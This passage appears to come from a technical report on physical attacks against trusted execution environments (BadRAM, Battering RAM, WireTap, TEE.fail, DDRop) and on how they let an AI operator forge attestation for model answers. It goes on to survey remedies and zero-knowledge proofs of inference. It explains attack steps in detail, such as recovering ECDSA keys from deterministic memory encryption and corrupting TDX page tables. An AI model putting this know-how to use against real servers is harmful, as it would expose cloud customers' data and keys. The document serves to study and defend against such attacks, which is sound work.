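With TDX, Intel restored part of the missing protection as an option. *TME-Box* (2024) describes how the processor can compute an authentication code for each 64-byte block and check it on every read. Intel calls this setting cryptographic integrity. The default setting, logical integrity, omits the code, and neither setting guarantees freshness.

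### BadRAM and Battering RAM: two addresses for one cell

Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the computer. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who changes this information can make two addresses lead to the same memory cell. If a 32-gigabyte module reports 64 gigabytes, for example, the processor assigns addresses to 32 gigabytes that do not exist, and those addresses lead to cells that already have other addresses.

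AMD's ownership table then fails to protect a confidential virtual machine (CVM), because it records who owns each address, not each cell. The hypervisor cannot write to the CVM's own address, but it can write to the same cell through the alias. It can also save the CVM's ciphertext and put it back later. According to *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk by the researchers, the method works on common DDR4 and newer DDR5 memory modules. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that the equipment costs less than $10 and that the researchers used it to fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected machines.

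AMD and Intel responded to BadRAM with updates. A verifier can now reject AMD machines whose reports show no check for aliases at startup, but this check finds only aliases that exist at that moment.

Battering RAM, announced in September 2025 by several of the same researchers, creates the alias after the server has started. Its interposer passes every signal through unchanged during startup, so the check finds nothing wrong. The attacker then switches it on, and it redirects some addresses to memory cells that belong to other addresses. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, says that the interposer cost less than €50 and that the attack leaves no trace. The attack works only on DDR4 memory.

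The attack let the researchers do different things on Intel and AMD servers. Intel's SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. If an attacker copies a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave at the same address, the processor decrypts it for them. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers could read and write any enclave's memory in plain text. This includes the Quoting Enclave, and Intel (2025) confirms that such an attack can target attestation keys. AMD uses a separate key for each virtual machine, so one virtual machine's key can't decrypt another's ciphertext. The researchers could still falsify attestation for a virtual machine under SEV-SNP.

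Intel says cryptographic integrity can add protection against attacks that use aliases. That setting is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but not on the older DDR4 servers that Battering RAM attacked.

### WireTap and TEE.fail: stealing a key by listening

Other attackers only listen. Their interposer changes nothing in memory, so an authentication code cannot expose it.

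Researchers have long known that an eavesdropper can learn something from the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues could see which memory addresses an enclave used because the processor does not encrypt them. Chuang and colleagues cite this paper for an estimate that the attack costs around $170,000, which made such attacks look like a problem only for governments and large companies.

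According to Keysight, WireTap, which Seto, Duran and colleagues presented in October 2025, lowered the cost of an attack to about $1,000. It also recovered the data itself, not only the addresses. The researchers extracted an SGX attestation key from a DDR4 server that Intel's attestation system still rated as fully trusted. Later that month, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, some of whom had also worked on WireTap, published TEE.fail, which does the same on DDR5 servers for less than $1,000. They say hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

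Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption while an enclave signs something. The signature scheme, ECDSA, requires a new secret random number *k* for every signature. For a message with hash *z* and a private key *d*, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The first comes from *k*, and the second is:

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

Here *n* is a public constant. Everything in this equation is public except *k* and *d*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key:

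$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

Signing software usually processes *k* in small pieces. A 256-bit *k* has 64 pieces of four bits each, for example. The software first prepares a table of 16 values, one for each possible piece, and then fetches the table entry for each piece of *k* in turn.

The processor encrypts the entries, but the encryption is deterministic, so the attacker can recognize them. The attacker records ciphertexts and builds a dictionary that links each one to a table entry. During signing, the attacker looks up each ciphertext that crosses the bus, and each match reveals four more bits of *k*. Once the attacker has all of *k*, they can calculate *d*. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key by observing only one signing operation.

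The attack also relies on the operator's ordinary control of the server. The interposer can monitor only one of the 16 or more memory channels on a TDX server, so the researchers changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache and paused the enclave so they could match their recordings to the right steps.

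The researchers stole Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Anyone who has this key can sign a quote for any software. The server they took it from had the status UpToDate, Intel's label for a machine that has all the required updates, so a verifier that requires the latest firmware would accept the forged quotes. The researchers also used the forged quotes to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.

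Besides forging quotes, an attacker can use the interposer to steal private keys directly from an enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this, without using Intel's keys, to an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its transactions confidential. The same method would expose an answer-signing key if its software signs with ECDSA. The operator could then sign false answers backed by a genuine quote.

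The defence against TDXRay, code whose memory use does not depend on secrets, does not stop TEE.fail, because TEE.fail recognizes the data at an address, not which addresses the code uses. On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its ECDSA code takes this precaution. AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature was on, but it cannot hide the signals on the bus.

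TEE.fail's equipment is bulky, and the researchers had to slow down the memory to record its traffic. A cloud company might notice this on one of its servers. But these drawbacks would hardly hinder an attacker who wants a PCK, because the attacker can extract one from a private machine that serves no customers.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDR5 transmits commands in a new format that makes the redirection in Battering RAM impractical, so for a time no one had altered protected data on a DDR5 server with an interposer. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) did this with an interposer that uses the bus's error handling to make a memory module ignore a write, and keeps the processor from detecting it. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were current. The attack became public in September 2026.

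The parts for the interposer cost $159 per system when the researchers bought enough for ten. This excludes labour and development costs, but the team has published the design, so later attackers can reuse it. The interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. It affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but the most serious results are for TDX.

On a TDX server, page tables translate the addresses that a CVM uses into physical addresses in memory. A hypervisor that could change these tables could give one CVM access to another's memory, so the TDX module manages them, and the processor encrypts each CVM's tables with that CVM's key.

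De Meulemeester and colleagues corrupted the tables as follows:

1. The attacker starts a CVM and arranges for a page of memory to contain chosen data, encrypted with that machine's key.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to use this page for a new page table.
3. The module tries to clear the page by writing empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
4. The processor reads the old ciphertext, which decrypts to the attacker's data, and treats it as page-table entries.

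The false entries let the attacker's CVM reach any physical address in the server. The researchers report that this step works every time. The attacker can then read another customer's data or forge an attestation.

**Reading a customer's memory.** The debug setting is in each CVM's control data, which the processor encrypts with that machine's key. As in the Fabricked attack on AMD, the attacker can only scramble this data, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Ten independent attempts would succeed with a probability of:

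$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory through the normal debugging commands. Afterwards it restores the original ciphertext, and the victim continues running with its attestation unchanged. This method works only with logical integrity, the default. With cryptographic integrity, the processor would detect that the replacement data had the wrong authentication code for the victim's key.

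**Forging a launch measurement.** For a signed answer, the more important target is the attacker's own CVM. The attacker starts a CVM with a backdoor, and the TDX module records its true measurement in the CVM's control data. The module encrypts this data with the CVM's own key, which the processor also uses when software inside the CVM writes to memory. The attacker can therefore use the false page tables to write any value there, including the measurement of an approved CVM. When the CVM requests a report, the TDX module produces a valid one with the false measurement.

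Cryptographic integrity does not stop this. An authentication code shows that the processor wrote the data with the right key, as it did here, but not which software requested the write. It also cannot reveal the dropped writes, because the old ciphertext still has its matching code.

The forged value is MRTD, the measurement of the virtual firmware. Malicious firmware that passes as genuine can also put false values in the registers that record the kernel and other software. The operator could then present any program as the one that runs the advertised model, put that program's answer-signing key in the quote, and use the key to sign any answer.

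*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it. This claim applies only to attacks that use interposers on current memory. Google's review of TDX 1.5 had already found a software flaw that let a hypervisor take over a CVM, but Intel could fix that flaw with an update.

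DDRop lets an attacker forge a measurement but leaves the signing key inside the chip, so the forgery is useful only on the machine with the interposer. An attacker who steals a PCK with TEE.fail can use it on any computer. DDRop's restriction may not matter to the operator of an AI service, who already has the server and needs the forgery to work only there.

The table below compares the physical attacks by their effect on attestation. The last column shows whether a verifier could protect itself by requiring newer firmware.

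| Attack | Public since | Equipment | Memory | Effect on attestation | Would newer firmware help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch on AMD | 2021 | About $42 | Not involved | Keys taken for every firmware version | No |
| BadRAM on AMD | 2024 | Under $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | False reports | Yes |
| Battering RAM on Intel and AMD | 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel keys exposed, false AMD reports | No |
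| WireTap on Intel | 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Attestation key taken | No |
| TEE.fail on Intel and AMD | 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel PCK taken | No |
| DDRop on Intel and AMD | 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | False measurements in Intel quotes | No |

The entry for TEE.fail understates the danger to AMD users. The researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, but they extracted other signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, and an attacker can use such keys to forge answers.

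### Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

In October 2025, Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are outside what its memory encryption protects against, as its 2021 paper had stated. It said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Later that month, Intel said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 attack does not change this position.

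AMD gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which says the company plans no mitigations because the attack falls outside its published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail.

The chip makers have a reasonable case. Intel disclosed the limits of its server design in 2021, and anyone who read the paper's table could have predicted attacks of this kind. Chip makers can also fairly treat a data centre's locks, guards and cameras as someone else's responsibility. But the marketing was less careful than the engineering papers. Buhren and Krachenfels quote a document from SEV's early years in which AMD promised that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access a customer's data.

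AMD also does not apply its scope rule consistently. It issued a remedy for BadRAM, although that attack requires tampering with a memory module. In December 2025 it released firmware against another attack on the secure processor, while saying that the attack needed physical access and was outside the threat model. AMD probably acted in these two cases because firmware could stop the attacks. Firmware cannot fix deterministic encryption, because the encryption circuits are part of the processor. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change them.

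A repair therefore has to wait for new chips. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting unrealistic because the client version of SGX did resist such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. The slowdown may not have to be as large as it was then. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that prevents replay and reports a 10% slowdown compared with the encryption that servers use now, but a chip maker would still have to build it.

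### Who can get to the machine?

De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the scope argument by pointing to the purpose of confidential computing, which is to protect data even from the cloud provider. DDRop needs one brief visit to install the interposer, and the attacker can do everything else remotely through software. They list three ways to get that visit:

- An insider, such as a technician or contractor, can reach the server racks.
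- Someone in the supply chain can install the interposer or a modified memory module before the server goes into use.
- A government or law-enforcement agency can compel the provider to give it access.

KU Leuven makes the same argument about Battering RAM, and mentions maintenance staff and the kind of large-scale surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed.

Besides physical access, DDRop assumes control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware. A technician, or someone who tampers with a server during delivery, does not normally have that control and would need an accomplice or a separate break-in. A government that compels the whole company to cooperate gets both kinds of access, and an operator that owns its servers has both from the start.

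Guards at a data centre can keep an interposer away from the servers inside, which protects the prompts those servers process. But an attacker can still extract a PCK from an unguarded server elsewhere and use it to sign quotes that pass the same checks as quotes from a guarded one. Intel now advises anyone relying on a quote to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says that platform owners can help by identifying which platform certificates belong to their machines.

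## Can a stolen attestation key be detected, revoked or made useless?

A verifier that accepts quotes from any genuine, fully updated chip will also accept forged quotes from anyone who has one such chip's key, even if every other chip is in a guarded data centre. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft. Verifiers can protect themselves better by accepting only specific machines, although this does little against an operator that attacks its own approved server.

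### What the TEE.fail team did with one key

With the stolen Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), Chuang and colleagues signed quotes for software that ran outside any TEE. One of these quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still received the status UpToDate, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. A careful verifier would have rejected those measurements, but a forger can sign approved measurements just as easily.

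The team also attacked a non-production instance of BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect Ethereum users' transactions from the operators who assemble them into blocks. With forged quotes, a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of customers without detection.

The most relevant target for AI was dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running packaged programs in TDX machines. The researchers ran a language model's front end without TEE protection, and it still passed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own.

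An operator could rent a GPU by the hour, forward the verifier's nonce to the rented machine, and get back a genuine GPU report containing that nonce. It could then send the report to the verifier with a forged CPU quote. The GPU report does not identify the CVM using the GPU, so the verifier cannot tell that the two documents come from different computers. The operator could then run a cheaper model on ordinary hardware and sign its answers as if they came from the advertised model.

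### Noticing a theft

An Intel quote comes with a certificate that identifies the server. A forged quote therefore identifies the server whose key the forger stole, and Intel can add that certificate to its revocation list. A verifier that checks the list will then reject everything signed with the key.

Before that can happen, someone has to recognize a forgery, and the forger can fill in every field with the expected value. A forger might be detected if they sign more answers than one server could compute, or use the same server's identity in two countries at once. A forger who imitates a single server and stays within its normal capacity would leave no such signs.

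Revocation is also only a small setback for the forger. A TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the survey, and the equipment is reusable, so a forger who loses one key mainly needs another processor.

A stolen key also casts doubt on genuine statements from the same server. If Intel revokes a key in June, it may be unclear whether the theft happened in May or a year earlier, and the thief can put any date on a false statement. An independent log of when each statement first appeared would help, but it could confirm as genuine only those that appeared before the theft.

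The owner of an affected Intel server can reset it, which creates new platform keys. An AMD chip whose root seed has leaked cannot be fixed this way, because the seed is in its fuses.

### Updates that retire old keys

If many chips have the same software flaw, the maker can fix it and retire all the keys from before the fix, without having to find every stolen key. Intel calls this TCB recovery. Updated servers get new PCKs, and Intel publishes new reference data that marks the older version as out of date, so verifiers can reject quotes signed with the old keys. AMD's versioned keys allow the same if the verifier sets a minimum version.

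Verifiers don't all get Intel's new data at the same time. They can request it on the day Intel discloses the flaw, but the default setting delays it by a year. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives the dates for the three latest rounds on its list:

| Round | Available on request | Used by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
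| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In December 2026, a verifier with the default setting will therefore still treat a TDX server without the February fixes as up to date. The delay gives operators time to update, but also gives an attacker a year to use a published flaw. A verifier of signed AI answers should request the new data immediately.

Retiring old keys does not help if the attack works on a fully updated server, as TEE.fail does, because the attacker can extract the new key too. It also does not help if the attacker has the secret from which the keys derive, such as the root seed of an AMD Milan chip. Attacks such as DDRop and *Mior* get a genuine chip to sign a false measurement, so there is no stolen key to retire.

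### The slow updates of 2022

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* (2022), better known as SGX.Fail, examined how long computer makers took to deliver the firmware that fixed six SGX flaws. They typically took almost two months, and much longer for some products. The paper then showed what an attacker could do before the fixes arrived.

Their main example was Secret, the confidential blockchain network. Every validator's enclave held the same master key, which could decrypt all the network's private transactions. The ÆPIC Leak flaw became public on 9 August 2022, but Intel planned to let unpatched machines keep passing attestation until 7 March 2023. The researchers bought a vulnerable PC, joined the network by following its public instructions, and extracted the master key.

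Secret stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, after the researchers alerted its developers. Intel moved the recovery forward to 29 November, although some popular servers and desktops were not covered until January. But anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before October could still extract the key later. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable. Revocation can stop future forgeries, but an attacker who already has a key to old data can still use it.

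The researchers' other example was PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the keys for Blu-ray discs. Its maker accepted out-of-date machines because customers would not put up with firmware updates just to watch a film. The researchers extracted an attestation key with Foreshadow, a flaw then four years old, and used that key to obtain the disc keys outside SGX.

Some of this has improved. Intel's certificates now identify individual servers, unlike the group signatures of Foreshadow's time. If their hypervisor supports it, operators can also install some of Intel's fixes without restarting the server, including all those in the February 2026 round. But the August 2025 round required new startup firmware on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. The one-year default is also longer than the seven months Intel planned to wait in 2022, so a verifier benefits from faster updates only if it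 requests the new data.

### Which forgers does each remedy stop?

Most remedies proposed since TEE.fail are meant to block the use of keys stolen from machines outside the verifier's control. An operator that attacks a server the verifier has already approved is much harder to stop.

| Remedy | Against a key from an outside machine | Against an operator attacking its approved server | Main cost |
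|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption with integrity and freshness | Works if the verifier rejects older chips | Blocks attacks on the memory bus | New processors |
| List of known machines | Works | Does not work | Checking every machine |
| Evidence of location | Works | Works only if someone else guards the building | Trusting that company and its records |
| GPU tied to CPU | Blocks borrowed GPU reports | Does not work | Changes to attestation |
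| Tamper-evident enclosure | Works only with a list of enclosed machines | Makes the attack harder | Inspections and slower repairs |
| Agreement between two makers | Forger needs a key from each | Operator needs an attack on each | At least twice the computation |
| Open root of trust | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Years of development |

### Encrypting memory properly

Memory encryption with integrity and freshness checks, as in early SGX, would stop TEE.fail and DDRop, but not leaks inside the processor or voltage glitching.

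Operators would have to buy new processors, and a forger can keep using a key from an older server as long as the verifier accepts such servers. The verifier would therefore have to reject every Intel server that TEE.fail affects. That may be reasonable for a few important audits, but a commercial service with thousands of those servers would probably resist it for years.

### Listing the machines

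A verifier can instead keep a list of approved servers and reject quotes from all others. Intel signs the certificate that contains a server's identifier, so a forger with the key from an unlisted server cannot pass it off as a key from a listed one. According to the survey, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

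Someone has to check each machine before it goes on the list, since its owner may already have extracted the key. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies, sends human witnesses to do this. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first of these checks, called a ceremony, covered five machines at two hosting companies. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 servers would need 2,000 ceremonies.

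Phala, another member, promises that the scheme will detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. That seems premature, because the survey found that only the witness checks were in operation and continuous monitoring was still planned. An attacker could install an interposer the day after a server passes its check.

### Proving that a server is in a data centre

A cloud company can vouch for its own servers, so outsiders don't have to visit them. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry of the company's TDX hosts. The verifier looks up the server's identifier, which is in the certificate. If the server is Google's, the registry returns its location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. A key extracted from a server that isn't Google's would fail this check.

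Google also ties each quote to a particular virtual machine. It hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the machine's identifier, and puts the result in one of the quote's registers. This prevents a customer from presenting a quote from someone else's machine. It wouldn't stop a thief who had the PCK of a Google server, because the thief could put any value in that register.

Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum, has added the registry lookup to its verification library, but it would prefer a system that any hosting company could use, such as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. There, the hosting company signs a statement that the server with a given identifier belongs to a named owner, and the verifier checks that the identifier matches the one in the quote's evidence.

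*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines no way to revoke a single endorsement. A hosting company can revoke the certificate that signed it, but this also cancels every other endorsement made under that certificate. The paper advises hosting companies to keep the validity period short, but Intel's tool sets it to five years by default.

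Bronk and colleagues also recommend resetting a server when it changes owners, which gives it a new identifier. The Ritual engineer's survey adds that forged quotes under the old identifier will then fail against current endorsements. That is true only if the verifier insists on a current endorsement. Otherwise, a thief with the old key can present forged quotes with the old endorsement until the key or the endorsement expires or is revoked. Google's online registry is safer in this respect, because Google could delete an entry and the next lookup would fail.

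Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data-centre operator could take an endorsed server out of the building and its endorsement would remain valid. They compare Intel's system with a more thorough one from Flashbots, where they both work. The Flashbots design uses a TPM, a separate security chip, to record the host's software, and checks that its measurements match those of the protected machine. It also limits the time allowed for a reply, to expose requests that travel to a distant computer and back. The design covers the hypervisor as well as the server's location, but it is harder to integrate than Intel's.

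The survey found no AMD equivalent of Intel's endorsements. The closest substitute is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. Its certificate names the cloud provider, but one theft could expose every server that shares the key.

All of these systems rely on the company that guards the building. That is reasonable if an AI developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, but a developer that owns the data centre is only vouching for itself.

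### Tying the GPU to the CPU

To stop attackers from borrowing GPU reports, the GPU could sign the identity of the CPU it is connected to. A report from a rented machine would then identify that machine's CPU, which would not match the one in the forged quote. Intel (2026) promotes TDX Connect, its extension for protecting the link between CPU and GPU, as end-to-end protection for AI, but a remote verifier also needs evidence of which two chips are linked.

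A stolen CPU key could still do harm even with a perfect link. The forger could put a genuine GPU in the server from which they took the key, collect a report that names the right CPU, and leave the GPU idle while a cheaper model runs elsewhere. This requires owning a suitable GPU rather than renting or borrowing one, which is no obstacle for an AI operator.

### Sealing the server

Banks and certificate authorities already keep keys in devices that erase the keys if someone opens the case. A similar enclosure around a server could contain a circuit that breaks when an intruder cuts through, or carry seals that inspectors check for damage. Either measure would address a weakness that software cannot, since De Meulemeester and colleagues can install their DDRop interposer in minutes.

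An enclosure protects only the server inside it, so the verifier also needs a list of enclosed servers. AI servers are awkward to seal because they need a lot of cooling and technicians have to replace failed parts. Each repair would require an inspector or a trusted way to open and reseal the case. If nobody inspected the seals for a year, an attacker could have copied a key at any time during that year. Inspectors would also need to check each server before it is sealed, in case an interposer is already inside.

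### Requiring two makers to agree

Suppose that a verifier accepts an answer only if an Intel server and an AMD server both sign it. With an invented 5% chance that a dishonest operator can forge each company's quotes, and independent failures, the chance that it can forge both is:

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

But the two companies' chips share some weaknesses, such as deterministic memory encryption. Suppose that 3 of each company's 5 percentage points come from a shared weakness that breaks both at once. Each then has about a 2.06% chance of failing separately when the shared weakness does not occur, and the chance of forging both becomes:

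$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.0206^2 \approx 3.04\%$$

That is 12 times the figure for independent failures. The operator might also be able to fake the NVIDIA GPUs in both servers. With a 5% chance of that, the totals are:

| Rule | Chance of a successful forgery |
|---|---|
| One CPU maker, plus NVIDIA | 9.75% |
| Two CPU makers with independent failures, plus NVIDIA | 5.2% |
| Two CPU makers with a shared weakness, plus NVIDIA | 7.9% |

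The operator would double its computation to reduce the risk from 9.75% to 7.9%. Using another maker's accelerator in one of the servers would mean they no longer both relied on the same maker's GPU, but different chips can round numbers differently, so the two answers might not match.

Even these figures are too optimistic if the operator is willing to attack its own servers. The DDRop interposer works on both Intel and AMD machines, though the researchers forged a measurement only on Intel's. To forge the AMD quote, an operator could use a Milan chip's root seed or, on a Zen 5 server without the latest fixes, Mior. The chance of forging each quote may then be close to 100%, in which case requiring both adds little protection.

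Using different operators would probably help more than using different chips. According to the survey, if several operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a false answer by getting a different result. But each operator needs a copy of the model, so the weights could leak from more places. The approach is therefore much more practical for public models than for secret ones.

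### Open hardware

A root of trust that outsiders can inspect would reduce the need to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on several parts of one. A chip would regenerate its key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. The manufacturer would also never have to put a key into the chip. The design would be public, and inspectors could compare finished chips with it using imaging that doesn't damage them.

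According to the survey, the key-generating part is a four-year programme, and the complete TEE still needs a feasibility study. Opening the design would not by itself fix deterministic memory encryption. An attacker could tap an open chip's memory bus in the same way unless its designers also encrypted memory properly.

### Statements that someone checks years later

Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) that Intel's attestation relies on and backdate a false statement to 2026. This would be a serious problem for a court or regulator that needs to know in 2040 which model produced an answer in 2026, but not for a customer who checks the answer within seconds.

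A forger can attack any link in the chain, so the maker's root certificate, the chip's key, the attestation key and the key that signs answers all need signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers. The GPU's chain needs them too. Intel says it was the first CPU maker to build such cryptography into its platforms, but its recovery page still describes attestation with ECDSA. The ownership endorsements that Bronk and colleagues specified in July 2026 also use elliptic-curve signatures.

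Operators can protect today's statements without waiting for new chips by putting each statement's hash in a public log, as long as many independent parties keep copies of the log. Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than elliptic-curve signatures. If a statement's hash was in those copies in 2026, the statement cannot have been forged in 2040, although someone could have signed it with a key stolen by 2026.

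## How do enclaves compare with other ways of proving what a model computed?

The remedies for stolen keys still leave the verifier relying on a chip maker, or on whoever guards the building. Four other ways of supporting a claim about an answer don't need a trusted chip:

| Method | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust | What the verifier needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE signature | Approved software on a genuine chip produced the answer | The chip makers and anyone with access to the hardware | The makers' root keys, the expected measurement and the hash of the weights | From about 1% to over a third of throughput |
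| Zero-knowledge proof | Certain weights give this answer under exact rules of arithmetic | Nobody, if the cryptography and the checking program are sound | A short commitment to the weights, and the proof | Roughly 40 to 100 times the original computation |
| Re-execution or fingerprint | The answer is close to what the weights produce | Nobody, if the verifier re-runs the model itself | The weights, the full input and sometimes the random seed | Little for the operator, but the verifier has to run the model |
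| Refereed computation | No participating server could show that the answer was wrong | At least one honest server, and the referee | Access to several servers that have the model | At least twice the original computation |
| Signed receipt | The operator made this claim | The operator | The operator's public key | Under a millisecond per answer |

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs, such as a model's weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them much as a hash does. After answering a prompt, it rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges about the equations.

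*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique called sumcheck, which keeps the verifier's work small. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. Sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms in *n* rounds of challenges, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover that starts with a false total will almost certainly fail the check.

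The prover has much more to do. For 4,096 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports committing to 117 billion numbers, 34 billion of them for the weights. GPUs are also built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while a proof needs exact arithmetic on larger whole numbers.

Proving has nevertheless become much faster. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems handle larger models at higher speeds:

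| System | Parameters | GPU | Tokens processed per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | H100 | 110 | 18.8 MB |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB |

Attestable is a start-up that labels its own figures alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The AI company Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference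 prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on a CPU.

Solberg points out that FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in a 1,024-token window, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an operator who cuts a reply short can still prove the shorter version.

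Sable, Solberg's own system, proves every generated token, the random sampling and the rule for when to stop. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

Sable and FlashProve also both prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can change with the order of the operations. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. These differences needn't make a model much worse, since Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. But one different token can change the rest of an answer, so an operator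 can't serve the ordinary model and reliably prove its answers afterwards. The operator has to serve the whole-number version to everyone who might want a proof.

A proof about secret weights also doesn't show that the model did much computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a nominally large model has trivial weights, such as zeros, that need far less computation. A TEE signature over the hash of secret weights doesn't rule out this attack either.

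### Proving a sample of the calculation

An operator can save work by proving only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the whole calculation of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving it with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The operator then reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights involved, so each check discloses a small part of the model.

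Song's FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project, is designed to keep everything hidden and to work with ordinary floating-point software. The serving software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. After the reply, another program commits to this record and proves a random sample of the steps. Each sampled step must be correct to within a calculated rounding error.

The guarantee is looser than that of a full proof. With the default settings, an operator can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. An operator that cheats on half of the steps escapes a single check half the time. It can also keep changing its commitment until it gets a favourable sample, because the sample depends on a hash of the commitment. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and draws 105 samples from each of three groups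 of steps. For one group, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most:

$$2^{64} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

Lowering the tolerated share of cheating from 50% to 10% would take 691 samples per group and make proving 6.6 times as expensive.

Even the stricter setting would not reliably catch an operator that ran the model honestly and then changed a few tokens. Song explicitly excludes this case, but changing a single token may be enough to turn "approve" into "reject". A TEE signature or a Sable proof would cover that token. Song also excludes some ways of skipping computation, one of which might save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt.

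FlashProve-Next has so far proved complete replies only from small models. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the whole process took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. This version used 153 samples and needed an outsider to supply the random seed. Proving a reply from a 4-billion-parameter model took 160 seconds, but with only six samples. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered part of the calculation and did not link it to the answer the customer received. Recording the data also slowed a 4-billion-parameter model's server by 1–13%, comparable to the slowdown from a TEE.

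Song lists several unfinished parts, including a full argument that the faster version hides everything it should and a mechanical check that the program matches the formal design. Song also suggests proving only 1% of replies. With each proof taking 103 times as much computation as inference, that would still roughly double the operator's computation.

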